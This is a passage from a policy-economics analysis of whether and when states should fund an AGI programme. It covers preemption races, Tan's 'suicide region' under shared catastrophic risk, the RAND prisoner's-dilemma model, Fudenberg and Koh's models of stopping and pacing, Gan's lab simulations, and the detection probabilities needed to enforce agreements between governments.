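The earlier project costs $250 billion and has a 30% chance of producing a system worth $600 billion. Suppose two states would each get the full $600 billion from their own system, with no discounting. The first to build expects to lose $70 billion. The second builds only if the first succeeded, and expects to gain 0.3 × (600 − 250) = $105 billion. Together they would expect to gain $35 billion if one of them went first, but neither has a reason to go first.

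Going first is the better choice only if the head start is worth at least $583 billion, almost the entire prize, in the 30% of cases where the project works. A state that doubts AGI is feasible should therefore go first only if it believes the race is very close to winner-takes-all.

### A state that already hosts the leading labs

The US government is a follower of American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year (Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*). Their spending for the year would match the $730 billion that Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized programme would cost over three years. The $250 billion programme in the running example equals about four months of the companies' spending. SpaceX alone plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres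 in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times.

Not all of this is AI spending, and most of the AI part pays for serving customers rather than training one enormous model. Still, another $250 billion of public money would mostly bid up the price of the same scarce chips. It would add more in areas that companies neglect, such as guarding models against foreign intelligence services, testing systems for dangers and building military tools that have no private buyer. The state could also pool chips that firms already own, as in Berg and Ho's estimate, which would cost much less than buying new ones.

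Public money would also buy more in a slump. Five of the largest technology companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. In a November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. A state in this position may do best to wait until private investors stop spending, when it could buy chips and data centres cheaply and keep the research going.

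The state could also take over a lab later, but the price of a lab, unlike the cost of building, rises as AGI gets closer. In February 2026 Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, already more than the cost of the whole example programme. American law requires the government to pay fair value for what it takes, and an option to buy something at its full market price has no financial value. A takeover is therefore worth considering only for benefits that the share price leaves out, such as military uses or the power to stop a dangerous deployment.

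President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917, and the government paid their owners for using them. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without authority from Congress, the Supreme Court made him return them. An AI lab would be harder to take over than a railway or a steel mill, since its researchers could resign. Companies that expected a takeover would also invest less, and the state would lose the private spending that lets it wait without spending much itself.

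Contracts signed early avoid much of this. A government could pay now for guaranteed access, reserved computing time and the right to inspect, while the labs still need customers and before the terms get worse. Washington has already begun to do some of this without owning a lab. Anthropic reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency this year to work on offensive cyber operations, and in June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models (Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

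It is less clear how large a lead would let Washington relax. Qian put that question to people in Washington who wanted tighter controls on China, and none of them had a clear answer. The answer depends on how much of the benefit the follower gets. With a seven-month lead, the state should have started well over a year ago if second place is worth nothing, but it can wait another year and a half if rivals catch up and share the benefits.

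### A middle power: build, pool or buy

Countries such as France, Canada and South Korea cannot outspend American companies. In 2025 the European Commission planned a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The four American companies spend that much in less than two weeks. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a joint European laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, costing €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. That is roughly 5% of Apollo-scale spending. South Korea chose to buy chips, and in October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply its government and companies with more than 260,000.

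Suppose that owning AGI would bring a middle power $10 billion a year, a tenth of the benefit in the running example, and that the price keeps falling at the 100% rate for five years. Buying access becomes possible in 12 months and brings $8 billion a year after fees. The table compares its choices:

| Choice | When it starts | What the country pays | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build alone | In 39 months | $9.5 billion | $162 billion |
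| Pool with nine similar countries | In 12 months | $9.5 billion | $181 billion |
| Buy access for good | In 12 months | $2 billion a year | $152 billion |
| Buy access, then build | In 12 months, then in 59 months | Fees, then $1.9 billion | $182 billion |

Pooling works because one system can serve every member, so ten countries together face the same decision as one large state. Buying access and building later does just as well, and ten governments don't have to agree on who hosts the data centre and who controls the result.

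A country that buys access to AI models can lose it, as the Commerce Department's order in June showed. If it lost access on the first day, it would have to build alone, which is worth $162 billion, or 11% less. The loss is that small only if the country can still get chips. A supplier that cut off the models might restrict chips too, so a buyer should secure power, trained staff and some computing capacity of its own before it needs them.

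Open-weight models are a cheaper form of insurance. Nobody can withdraw a model that a country has downloaded, and the best ones trail closed models by about four months. Most of the best are Chinese. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on building working cyberattacks, so a government that relies on these models would need its own safeguards. Developers could also stop releasing them. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and that Meta, once the most vocal advocate of open models, appeared to be backing away from them.

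## Shared catastrophe: does a greater danger slow a race?

In the races described so far, the worst outcome for a state was to pay for a system and lose, or to come second. An AGI that escaped its builders' control could also harm states that did not help build it. One might expect two governments that both feared such a disaster to slow down, much as fear of nuclear war restrained Washington and Moscow.

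In *The Suicide Region* (2025), finance researcher David Tan models a preemption race with a catastrophe that hurts both rivals equally, and concludes that a worse catastrophe does not slow them down. The formula for the follower's share used earlier comes from the paper's May 2026 revision, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

### Why the loss cancels

Two states can each deploy AGI at a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and worth *V* in total, of which the follower gets the share *S* and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*, whichever of them caused it. The two positions are then worth

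Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Suppose AGI costs $250 billion, has an 80% chance of being safe, and gives the winner the whole $500 billion prize. A catastrophe would cost each state $1,000 billion. The leader expects $400 billion from the prize and $200 billion of damage, and pays $250 billion, so it loses $50 billion on average. The follower gets no prize and suffers the same expected damage, so it loses $200 billion on average. Leading is a bad deal, but $150 billion better than following. If a catastrophe would cost each state $5,000 billion instead, the leader loses $850 billion on average and the follower $1,000 billion, so the difference is still $150 billion.

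A state prefers leading once *V* passes the level at which the two positions are equal. The damage appears on both sides of that equation and drops out, which leaves

*V* = *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*]

With these numbers the trigger is $312.5 billion, whatever the value of *D*.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its rival also fears retaliation, so it loses nothing by waiting. The damage then lowers only the payoff from striking, and the trigger becomes [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*, which rises with *D*. In a January 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan wrote that in the AGI race "the rational move is to ignore the risk".

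That is too strong even within the model. The size of the catastrophe does not affect the trigger, but its probability does, because an unsafe system also destroys the prize. If the chance that AGI is safe fell from 80% to 40%, the trigger would double to $625 billion. But the risk does little to deter a state when the prize is large. With a prize of $2,000 billion, a state would still rather lead than follow as long as the system had more than a 12.5% chance of being safe.

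### The suicide region

A leader that would rather lead than follow may still expect to lose money. It breaks even only when the prize reaches

*V* = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)*π*]

A planner who added up the gains and losses of both states would count the damage twice, and would deploy only above

*V* = [*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

The table gives the three triggers for the example.

| Prize needed before | Catastrophe costs each state $1,000 billion | Catastrophe costs each state $5,000 billion |
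|---|---|---|
| Leading beats following | $312.5 billion | $312.5 billion |
| The leader breaks even | $562.5 billion | $1,562.5 billion |
| The planner would deploy | $812.5 billion | $2,812.5 billion |

Tan calls the range between the first two triggers the "suicide region". Inside it, each state would deploy to avoid coming second, although it expects to be worse off than if nobody had deployed. A fivefold increase in the damage widens the region from $250 billion to $1,250 billion. (The proof in the revised paper subtracts the triggers in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.)

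Some deployments outside the region are also harmful. If the prize is $2,000 billion and the catastrophe would cost each state $5,000 billion, the leader expects to gain $350 billion and the follower to lose $1,000 billion. Even a government that refused to deploy at a loss would deploy here, because it expects a gain. The planner counts only the two rivals. A planner who also counted the rest of the world would require a larger prize before deploying.

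Tan also assumes that a system becomes safer the longer researchers work on it, with *π* = 1 − e^(−*λτ*) after *τ* years, so each trigger corresponds to a date. Suppose that *λ* is 20% a year, the prize is $2,000 billion and the cost stays at $250 billion. Whatever the size of the catastrophe, leading beats following after eight months, when the system has a 12.5% chance of being safe. The planner would not even break even until 4.1 years had passed if the catastrophe cost each state $1,000 billion, or 9.6 years if it cost $5,000 billion.

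### A state that thinks itself safer

The damage cancels only if both states' systems are equally likely to be safe. If a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, it has another reason to go first. In a winner-takes-all race, the advantage of leading is

*π*ₛₑₗ𝒻*V* − *I* + *D*(*π*ₛₑₗ𝒻 − *π*ᵣᵢᵥₐₗ)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in how Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman explain why they are building AI that they consider dangerous.

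A greater danger makes the race faster if, for example, a state puts its own chance of a safe system at 80% and its rival's at 70%. If a catastrophe would cost the state $1,000 billion, the premium is $100 billion, and its trigger falls from $312.5 billion to $187.5 billion. At $5,000 billion, the premium is $500 billion, twice the cost of the programme. The state would then pay for an AGI that brought it no benefit, just to keep its rival from deploying one. It would do so even if its advantage in safety were only five percentage points.

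Both governments can believe they are the safer one, though at most one is right. The premium also depends on the rival giving up once it has lost. If the rival deploys its own system a few months later, the world faces the second danger anyway, and the first state has gained little safety by hurrying. A state that thought itself the less safe of the two would have a reason to hold back, though few governments are likely to see themselves that way. With the 70% and 80% reversed and a catastrophe costing $5,000 billion, such a state's trigger would be $1,071 billion.

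The premium is also why Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would slow the race. Such a disaster might convince governments that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but a higher *D* either cancels out or increases the premium. The disaster would probably also convince them that their own systems were less safe, which would lower *π* and raise the trigger. Tan leaves this effect out of the argument.

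### Making the leader pay, or share

Tan proposes two ways to close the gap. One is a liability that falls only on the state or company that deploys. Since the follower doesn't owe it, it cannot cancel. In a winner-takes-all race, a liability of 2*D* raises the leader's trigger to the planner's, since the leader then bears an extra cost equal to the damage to both states. In the example that is $2,000 billion for the smaller catastrophe and $10,000 billion, about a third of a year's American GDP, for the larger. (The December draft had a different rule, which required no liability at all in a winner-takes-all race. On the same equations, even getting the leader to its original break-even point takes a liability of *D*.)

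Nobody could collect this money after a catastrophe that ended civilisation, so the deployer would have to post it beforehand, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. The deployer would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. Tan accepts that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the rule is more useful for disasters that people would survive.

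The formula multiplies the liability by the 20% chance that the system is unsafe, but under the rule a deployer without a certificate would always forfeit its deposit. A $400 billion deposit would therefore have the same effect on that deployer as the formula's $2,000 billion liability. A deployer with a certificate would pay nothing, so the outcome would depend on how good the certifier was.

Even under the full liability, a state may still deploy at an expected loss to itself. If a catastrophe costs $1,000 billion and the liability is $2,000 billion, a state whose prize is $900 billion expects to lose $130 billion by leading and $200 billion by following, so it leads. The two states together still gain if the forfeited money stays within them.

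It is also unclear who would hold the deposit. A government could demand one from its own labs, but no authority could demand one from the United States or China, and a state that ran its own programme would be paying itself. Even the rules for companies fall far short of a deposit scheme. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no penalties (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

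The other remedy is to share the prize. The leader's trigger equals the planner's when the follower's share is

*S* = (1 − *π*)*D* / [*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*]

That share is about 0.31 if the catastrophe costs each state $1,000 billion, and 0.44 if it costs $5,000 billion. At that share all three triggers coincide, so no state deploys at a loss. The share never exceeds one half, however large the damage.

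Tan suggests a treaty version of the "windfall clause", a 2020 proposal that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. But Tan sets the follower's share at zero because the winner would dominate every other state, and a state that powerful could ignore the treaty. A promise to share is most believable when the winner isn't dominant, but then the follower would get a good part of the prize even without a treaty.

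The suicide region may not exist at all in that case. Tan's Proposition 2 says that it exists when *D* is greater than [*πV*(1 − 2*S*) − *I*]/(1 − *π*). This does not follow from the two triggers, neither of which contains *V*. Comparing them directly gives

*D* > *SI* / [(1 − 2*S*)(1 − *π*)]

If the winner takes everything, any danger creates the region. In that case the printed condition instead tests whether today's prize is below the leader's break-even point. For a prize of $2,000 billion, it requires a catastrophe of more than $6,750 billion, although the table shows a region for a catastrophe of $1,000 billion.

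The corrected condition matters more when the follower gets part of the prize. If, as assumed earlier, the follower copies the system cheaply and then shares the benefits, a three-year lead leaves it 43% of the prize. The region then appears only if the catastrophe would cost each state more than $3.9 trillion. With a seven-month lead, closer to what Chinese developers have faced so far, the threshold is about $21 trillion. Both thresholds optimistically assume that the follower's copy adds no danger of its own.

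Gan's results also suggest that the prize matters more than the liability, at least among companies. Gan simulates three competing labs and separates the contest for the prize from the danger that each lab ignores because it falls on the others. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common speed limit. At a 25% chance, it closes 69%. These shares depend on which factor is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% and 44% of the gap, respectively. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the figures are not estimates of the real risk.

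### If neither state deploys

Tan set out to explain why states race when real options theory predicts that uncertainty will make them wait. But Tan's triggers come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, so volatility doesn't affect them. Tan acknowledges this and leaves it to later work to price the option to wait, so the puzzle remains. Weeds found that high volatility can lead both rivals to hold back, but Tan's equations don't show whether a shared danger would make that easier or harder.

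The equations also treat the whole $250 billion as spent on the day of deployment. A national programme would have spent most of it earlier, so that part should not count in the decision to deploy. When two states both have finished systems, leading is better than following for any prize, however small the chance that the system is safe. Bostrom recommends a pause at this point, when a rival with its own finished system would make it hardest to keep.

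A more basic problem is that comparing leading with following leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys, in which case neither gains or loses anything. With a prize of $500 billion and a catastrophe costing $1,000 billion, leading is worth −$50 billion, so a state that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too. The same is true throughout the suicide region, where by definition the leader expects a loss. The states may still race there if they distrust each other, but they may also both hold back.

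*Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) makes the general point that preempting as soon as leading is worth more than following is the most aggressive behaviour an equilibrium allows. Less aggressive equilibria are possible if waiting is worth enough to the players, and preemption becomes inevitable only when leading is worth more than any way of continuing the game.

However, restraint is fragile if leading will become profitable later. With a prize of $500 billion and a catastrophe costing $1,000 billion, leading becomes profitable once the programme's price falls below $200 billion. At the 100% rate of decline used earlier, that takes less than three months. Each state would then want to go first, and they would undercut each other's start dates until one started today, as in the race for the whole prize. Better safety research has the same effect because it also eventually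 makes leading profitable.

When prices are falling, restraint lasts only if leading would be a loss even with a free system. The expected damage, (1 − *π*)*D*, must therefore exceed the expected prize, *πV*. If the chance that the system is safe stays at 80%, the catastrophe must cost each state more than four times the prize. That threshold is $8 trillion for a prize of $2 trillion, and $120 trillion, roughly a year of world output, for a prize of $30 trillion. People who expect AGI to risk human extinction would say this condition is easily met, while those who expect severe but survivable accidents would probably disagree.

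### Where a shared loss does deter

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), includes the outcome in which both states hold back. Each of two countries chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has a one-half chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear a loss *c*, which corresponds to the expected damage (1 − *π*)*D* in Tan's model.

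Suppose the first country gets $2,000 billion and the second gets nothing, and a country at the baseline pace has a 20% chance of beating one that accelerates. The table shows one state's expected payoff, in billions of dollars, for the two sizes of catastrophe used above.

| This state | Its rival | Shared loss of 200 | Shared loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 1,000 | 1,000 |
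| Accelerates | Holds back | 1,400 | 600 |
| Holds back | Accelerates | 200 | −600 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 800 | 0 |

When the shared loss is $200 billion, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, although both states would prefer the outcome in which both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the loss is $1,000 billion, a state whose rival holds back does better by holding back as well, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is stable too, and the problem becomes one of coordination. The dividing line is

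*c* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

or $600 billion here. The right-hand side is what a state gains in expected prize by accelerating against a rival that does not.

If the rival accelerates, the loss cancels in this model as it does in Tan's, and accelerating is better by $600 billion in both columns. **The two models differ over whether the catastrophe would threaten a state that held back when its rival did too.** In Tan's comparison the rival deploys anyway, so a state cannot avoid the danger by waiting. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two states that both hold back avoid it completely, so a state that accelerates alone creates the danger and has to count the whole loss.

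How much a greater danger helps therefore depends on trust. A state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. This threshold falls as the shared loss *c* grows, from 60% at $1,000 billion to 30% at $2,000 billion, but it never reaches zero.

The model makes restraint look more attractive than it would be, because it assumes that both states keep an even chance at the prize and that the baseline pace carries no risk of catastrophe. If caution only reduced the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, restraint would avoid 5 percentage points of risk instead of 20. A catastrophe would then have to cost each state more than $12 trillion, instead of $3 trillion, for restraint to be stable.

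Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that enough danger can lead a state to pause even when its rival keeps racing. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% chance that a win ends in catastrophe, while pausing makes a win completely safe. When the states are equal, the winner takes all and there is little doubt about the technology, their formulas imply that a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. It should pause even against a racing rival if a catastrophe would be more than about 8.9 times as bad.

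The higher threshold exists because the danger depends on who wins, and a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning. That chance is oddly high for a state that has stopped development, so I put less weight on this result than on the lower threshold. States also have options besides racing and pausing. In Root's (2026) model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, mutual cooperation between the United States and China produces the most growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

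In a one-time choice of pace, neither state can respond to the other. Abraham and colleagues therefore also study a race that continues until AGI arrives. Both states agree to hold back, and if either breaks the agreement, both accelerate for good. Suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and that the two paces earn the same until then. A state that cheats has one year before its rival responds, and only a 10% chance that AGI arrives in that year. Its $600 billion advantage is worth only $60 billion on average, so a shared loss of $200 billion is enough to keep both states to the agreement, although the same loss left them racing in the one-time choice.

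In this version too, acceleration affects who gets AGI but not when, so the model leaves out one of the main aims of a crash programme, which is to get AGI sooner. Its result also depends on how quickly each state notices that the other has sped up. The $200 billion loss would still be enough to prevent cheating if that took three years, but not if it took four.

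## Stopping together: observation, trust and the pace of a race

In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries choose only how fast to go, and one of them is certain to build AGI. A real developer could also stop. Weeds found that two rivals can hold back together before either has started. But the leading AI companies have already started, and a government that joined them would have to decide how far to go. If it could count on its rival to stop when it did, it could wait for cheaper chips and better safety research, as a state without rivals can.

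At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with these remarks and ask why a joint pause is so hard to achieve.

### Where two rivals stop

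Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that improve their technology at the same constant rate until each stops for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Until both have stopped, a disaster could end both companies' profits forever. The risk of disaster at any moment depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies. Fudenberg and Koh note that the players could also be states.

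A company should continue for another month if the month would raise all its later profits by a percentage larger than the chance of losing them all. If the month would add 2%, the company should continue at a 1% risk of disaster and stop once the risk passes 2%. The size of the profits doesn't matter, because the gain and the expected loss both grow in proportion to it. In Tan's model, by contrast, a larger prize strengthened the case for racing.

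The proportion depends on how far the rival has progressed. When the two companies are close, a small improvement wins over many customers, while a company far ahead has few left to win. Fudenberg and Koh use this to find two benchmarks. The lower one is the point where a company would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper one is the point where it would stop if the two were level and it expected the rival to stay there. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the more advanced technology always ends up between these two points.

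In one example, a company that is a year ahead gets 73% of the market, and a company's profits grow at 30% for each year of its own progress. The hazard rate of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year. The race ends after 1.9 to 3.5 years. The chance of disaster is 44% if it ends after 1.9 years and 78% if it ends after 3.5. If the companies split the market equally whatever they did, they would stop after one year, with a 22% chance of disaster.

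The companies never go past the upper point because, once there, each would want to stop if its rival had just stopped. Either company can therefore end the race by stopping first, and both prefer that to going on. Because a company that stops also makes its rival stop, the full size of the catastrophe enters its decision. In Tan's comparison, it cancelled out because the rival would deploy whatever the state did.

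### When the news arrives late

Now suppose that news of a stop reaches the rival only after a random delay. During the delay, the technology of the company that stopped first stays frozen while its rival pulls ahead and the hazard continues. If the average delay is long enough, neither company gains by stopping first, and both may race until a disaster occurs.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a year of progress raises a company's profits at a rate of 50% and lowers its rival's at 25%, the interest rate is 10%, and racing would lead to disaster after one year on average. Racing forever is self-sustaining only if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, because companies facing near-certain ruin will tolerate a very slow response.

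If news of a stop arrives fast enough, both companies stop, but later than the upper point. Each would like to stop second, because the second company keeps advancing until it learns that the first has stopped, and so finishes slightly ahead. A shorter delay makes that lead worth less, but each extra month of racing still costs both companies the same. The average overshoot is therefore at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

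### Trust

So far, each company has known that the other was willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may never stop. For a government, this could be a rival that doesn't believe in the danger or can't control its own military. The table uses the numbers from the last example, with an average delay of two years.

| Chance, in each company's view, that its rival is willing to stop | What happens |
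|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Both may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Two willing companies will probably stop (at 50% trust, the chance that they race forever is at most 4%) |

Two companies can stop in two ways, and each way sets one of the limits. They can both stop on a date they expect each other to keep, but then each is tempted to carry on for a while and check that the other has really stopped. Or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it learns of this, which takes more trust in this example.

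Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because the rival follows sooner. It also makes it less risky to carry on and check whether the rival has stopped, which undermines an agreement to stop on a set date. Suppose each company thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive, an agreed stop can work, because a company that waited to check would be exposed to the hazard for too long. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, the risk of waiting to check is low enough to undermine the agreed stop, but the rival's response is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first is worthwhile.

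Two governments that barely trusted each other could therefore build an inspection system that at first made restraint harder. With these numbers, this happens only when trust is between about 7% and 12%, and nobody could measure a government's trust that precisely. A more robust lesson is that monitoring can't fully replace trust. If each side thinks the chance that the other would stop is below about 5%, they race to disaster even with instant detection.

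In the model, the danger also ends when development ends. If a finished system stays dangerous, stopping protects a developer only from a further rise in the hazard, so a high but steady hazard gives it no reason to stop. Suppose that interest is 5% and another year of progress would add one percentage point to the yearly hazard. A developer facing a 2% hazard should stop when a year's progress adds less than 14% to its profits. One facing a 10% hazard should continue until the gain falls below 7%, because it expects to survive for less time and so loses less from a further rise in the hazard.

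### Slowing down instead of stopping

Fudenberg and Koh treat a stop as permanent because of the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure afterwards. This assumption seems to fit a company that gives up on AGI better than a government that suspends a programme. Their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets developers slow down, pause and resume. They wrote it after Amodei called in September for "pacing the frontier", an idea that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported.

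In this model, safety research raises a threshold at a steady rate that is slower than a developer's full speed. There is a hazard only while the more advanced developer is above the threshold. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

In an example with two developers, each one's profits grow at 8% for each year of its own full-speed progress and shrink at 4% for each year of its rival's, and the threshold moves at half of full speed. If both race instead of pacing, each developer's profits grow 2 percentage points a year faster, so they can't sustain pacing when the hazard above the threshold is below 2% a year. Against a rival that is racing anyway, a developer gains 4 points a year by racing too. When the hazard is above 4%, each developer would therefore rather slow down even if its rival did not, so racing by both is no longer stable. Between 2% and 4%, both pacing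 and racing are stable, and developers can keep pacing if each would respond to any departure by racing permanently.

Faster safety research lowers both limits, so it makes pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and a rival may see a breach only when the model comes out. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the longest detection lag that pacing can survive. With the numbers above, a 3% hazard and 5% interest, it is about 20 years. But if profits depend almost entirely on relative position, growing at 100% for each year of a developer's own progress and shrinking at 97% for each year of its rival's, the longest lag is nine months.

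Military rivals are probably closer to the second case. A state that keeps its system in a guarded building, to prevent theft or to study it safely, also makes its progress hard for a rival to see. If it wanted the rival to hold back, it would have to let inspectors in.

### How many developers, and what a public one adds

Fudenberg and Koh's developers choose how far and how fast to go. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety makes its AGI less likely to end in doom. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

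They also find that when there are more than a critical number of firms, the firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that number, a firm expects to gain by achieving AGI. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is the logic of Tan's suicide region, except that here firms enter it because there are too many of them.

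Extra resources always bring AGI forward. They also make AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend some of the money on safety, but more dangerous if it is above. A government that subsidises or restricts computing power could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on a critical number that nobody has estimated.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety ahead of speed can improve the outcome in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, such a project offers a safer route to AGI and also leads private competitors to behave more cautiously. Presumably a firm has less reason to hurry because losing to a safe project is less bad for it than losing to a reckless one. Tan's saviour premium has the opposite effect, since a state hurries when it thinks its rival is the more dangerous one.

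The U.S.-China Commission proposed a programme for "racing" to AGI, which is nearly the opposite of a cautious one. A racing programme would add another competitor and take chips and researchers from the others, without the calming effect of a cautious programme. A cautious programme would have to stay cautious while private labs were ahead of it, and Congress might not keep funding it.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

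Gan uses a simulation to estimate the harm from racing. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
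| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Each lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan measures this danger as cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, the labs would accept a month's delay in exchange for a reduction of 0.0025, which is the value lost by waiting a month at 3% a year. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much. About 0.005 of the difference arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

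The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75%, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would move at that speed. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on those inputs, as does the earlier finding that the contest explains about 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule.

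The model also fails if the whole period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, because no strength of contest then makes the labs choose the assumed speed. Doubling the full-speed period to 36 months lengthens the period under the common rule to 84 months. The scenario is illustrative, so its numbers are most useful for comparing policies.

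In that comparison, safety spending reduces the risk much less without a common rule. If the labs had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would race harder and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. The same spending under a common rule reduces it to 4%. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's speed, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will slow down in response to a credible commitment, but Gan finds that the response depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of a lab's value.

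Publishing every finding immediately would make the labs slow to the common rule's pace, because nobody could get ahead. A government would be unlikely to accept that, since foreign labs would read the findings too. It could impose a speed limit on its own companies for far less than the cost of a $250 billion programme, but it can't impose anything on a foreign rival.

### When the rivals are governments

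Governments have more reason than companies to stop. A company in Fudenberg and Koh's model loses only its profits in a disaster, and they point out that restraint would be easier if it also counted the losses of others. Suppose that in a disaster a state would lose its AI and four times the AI's value in other damage. It should then stop when the risk of disaster reaches a fifth of the proportional gain from continuing. If another month would add 2% to its benefits, it should stop at a monthly risk of 0.4%, instead of the 2% that would apply if it lost only the AI.

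No court can punish a government for breaking an agreement, so the only penalty is that the other side starts again. That threat is believable only if the other side has kept the means to restart. A state that dismantled its labs as a gesture of goodwill would give up its power to deter cheating. A state therefore has a reason to pay for the cheap parts of a first stage, such as sites, permits and trained staff, even if it hopes never to use them.

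Openness between governments can also backfire. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that information about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. States that learn they are far apart have more room to be careful, while states that learn they are close have more reason to cut corners. The inspections that an agreement needs would therefore make a race between close rivals more dangerous if the agreement broke down. Inspectors' reports could also expose military secrets.

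### What waiting together is worth

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a condition for two states to keep an agreement voluntarily. Inspectors have to catch a cheat, in time for the other state to respond, with a probability of at least

1 − (*C* − *R*) / (*T* − *R*)

where *C* is what a state gains if both keep the agreement, *R* what it gains if both race, and *T* what it gains by cheating without being caught in time.

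In the earlier race for a $2,000 billion prize, two states that both built today and split the prize gained $750 billion each. If both waited 20 months, until the price had fallen to $48 billion, each would gain $877 billion in today's money. The agreement would therefore restore $127 billion of the value of waiting to each state. But a state that secretly built today and took the whole prize would gain $1,750 billion. To deter this, inspectors would have to catch a cheating state 87% of the time.

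Now suppose that AGI built today has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would destroy the prize and do further damage to each state, and that safety research halves this chance over the 20 months.

| Further damage to each state | Both build today | Both wait 20 months | Cheat and get away with it | Chance of being caught needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
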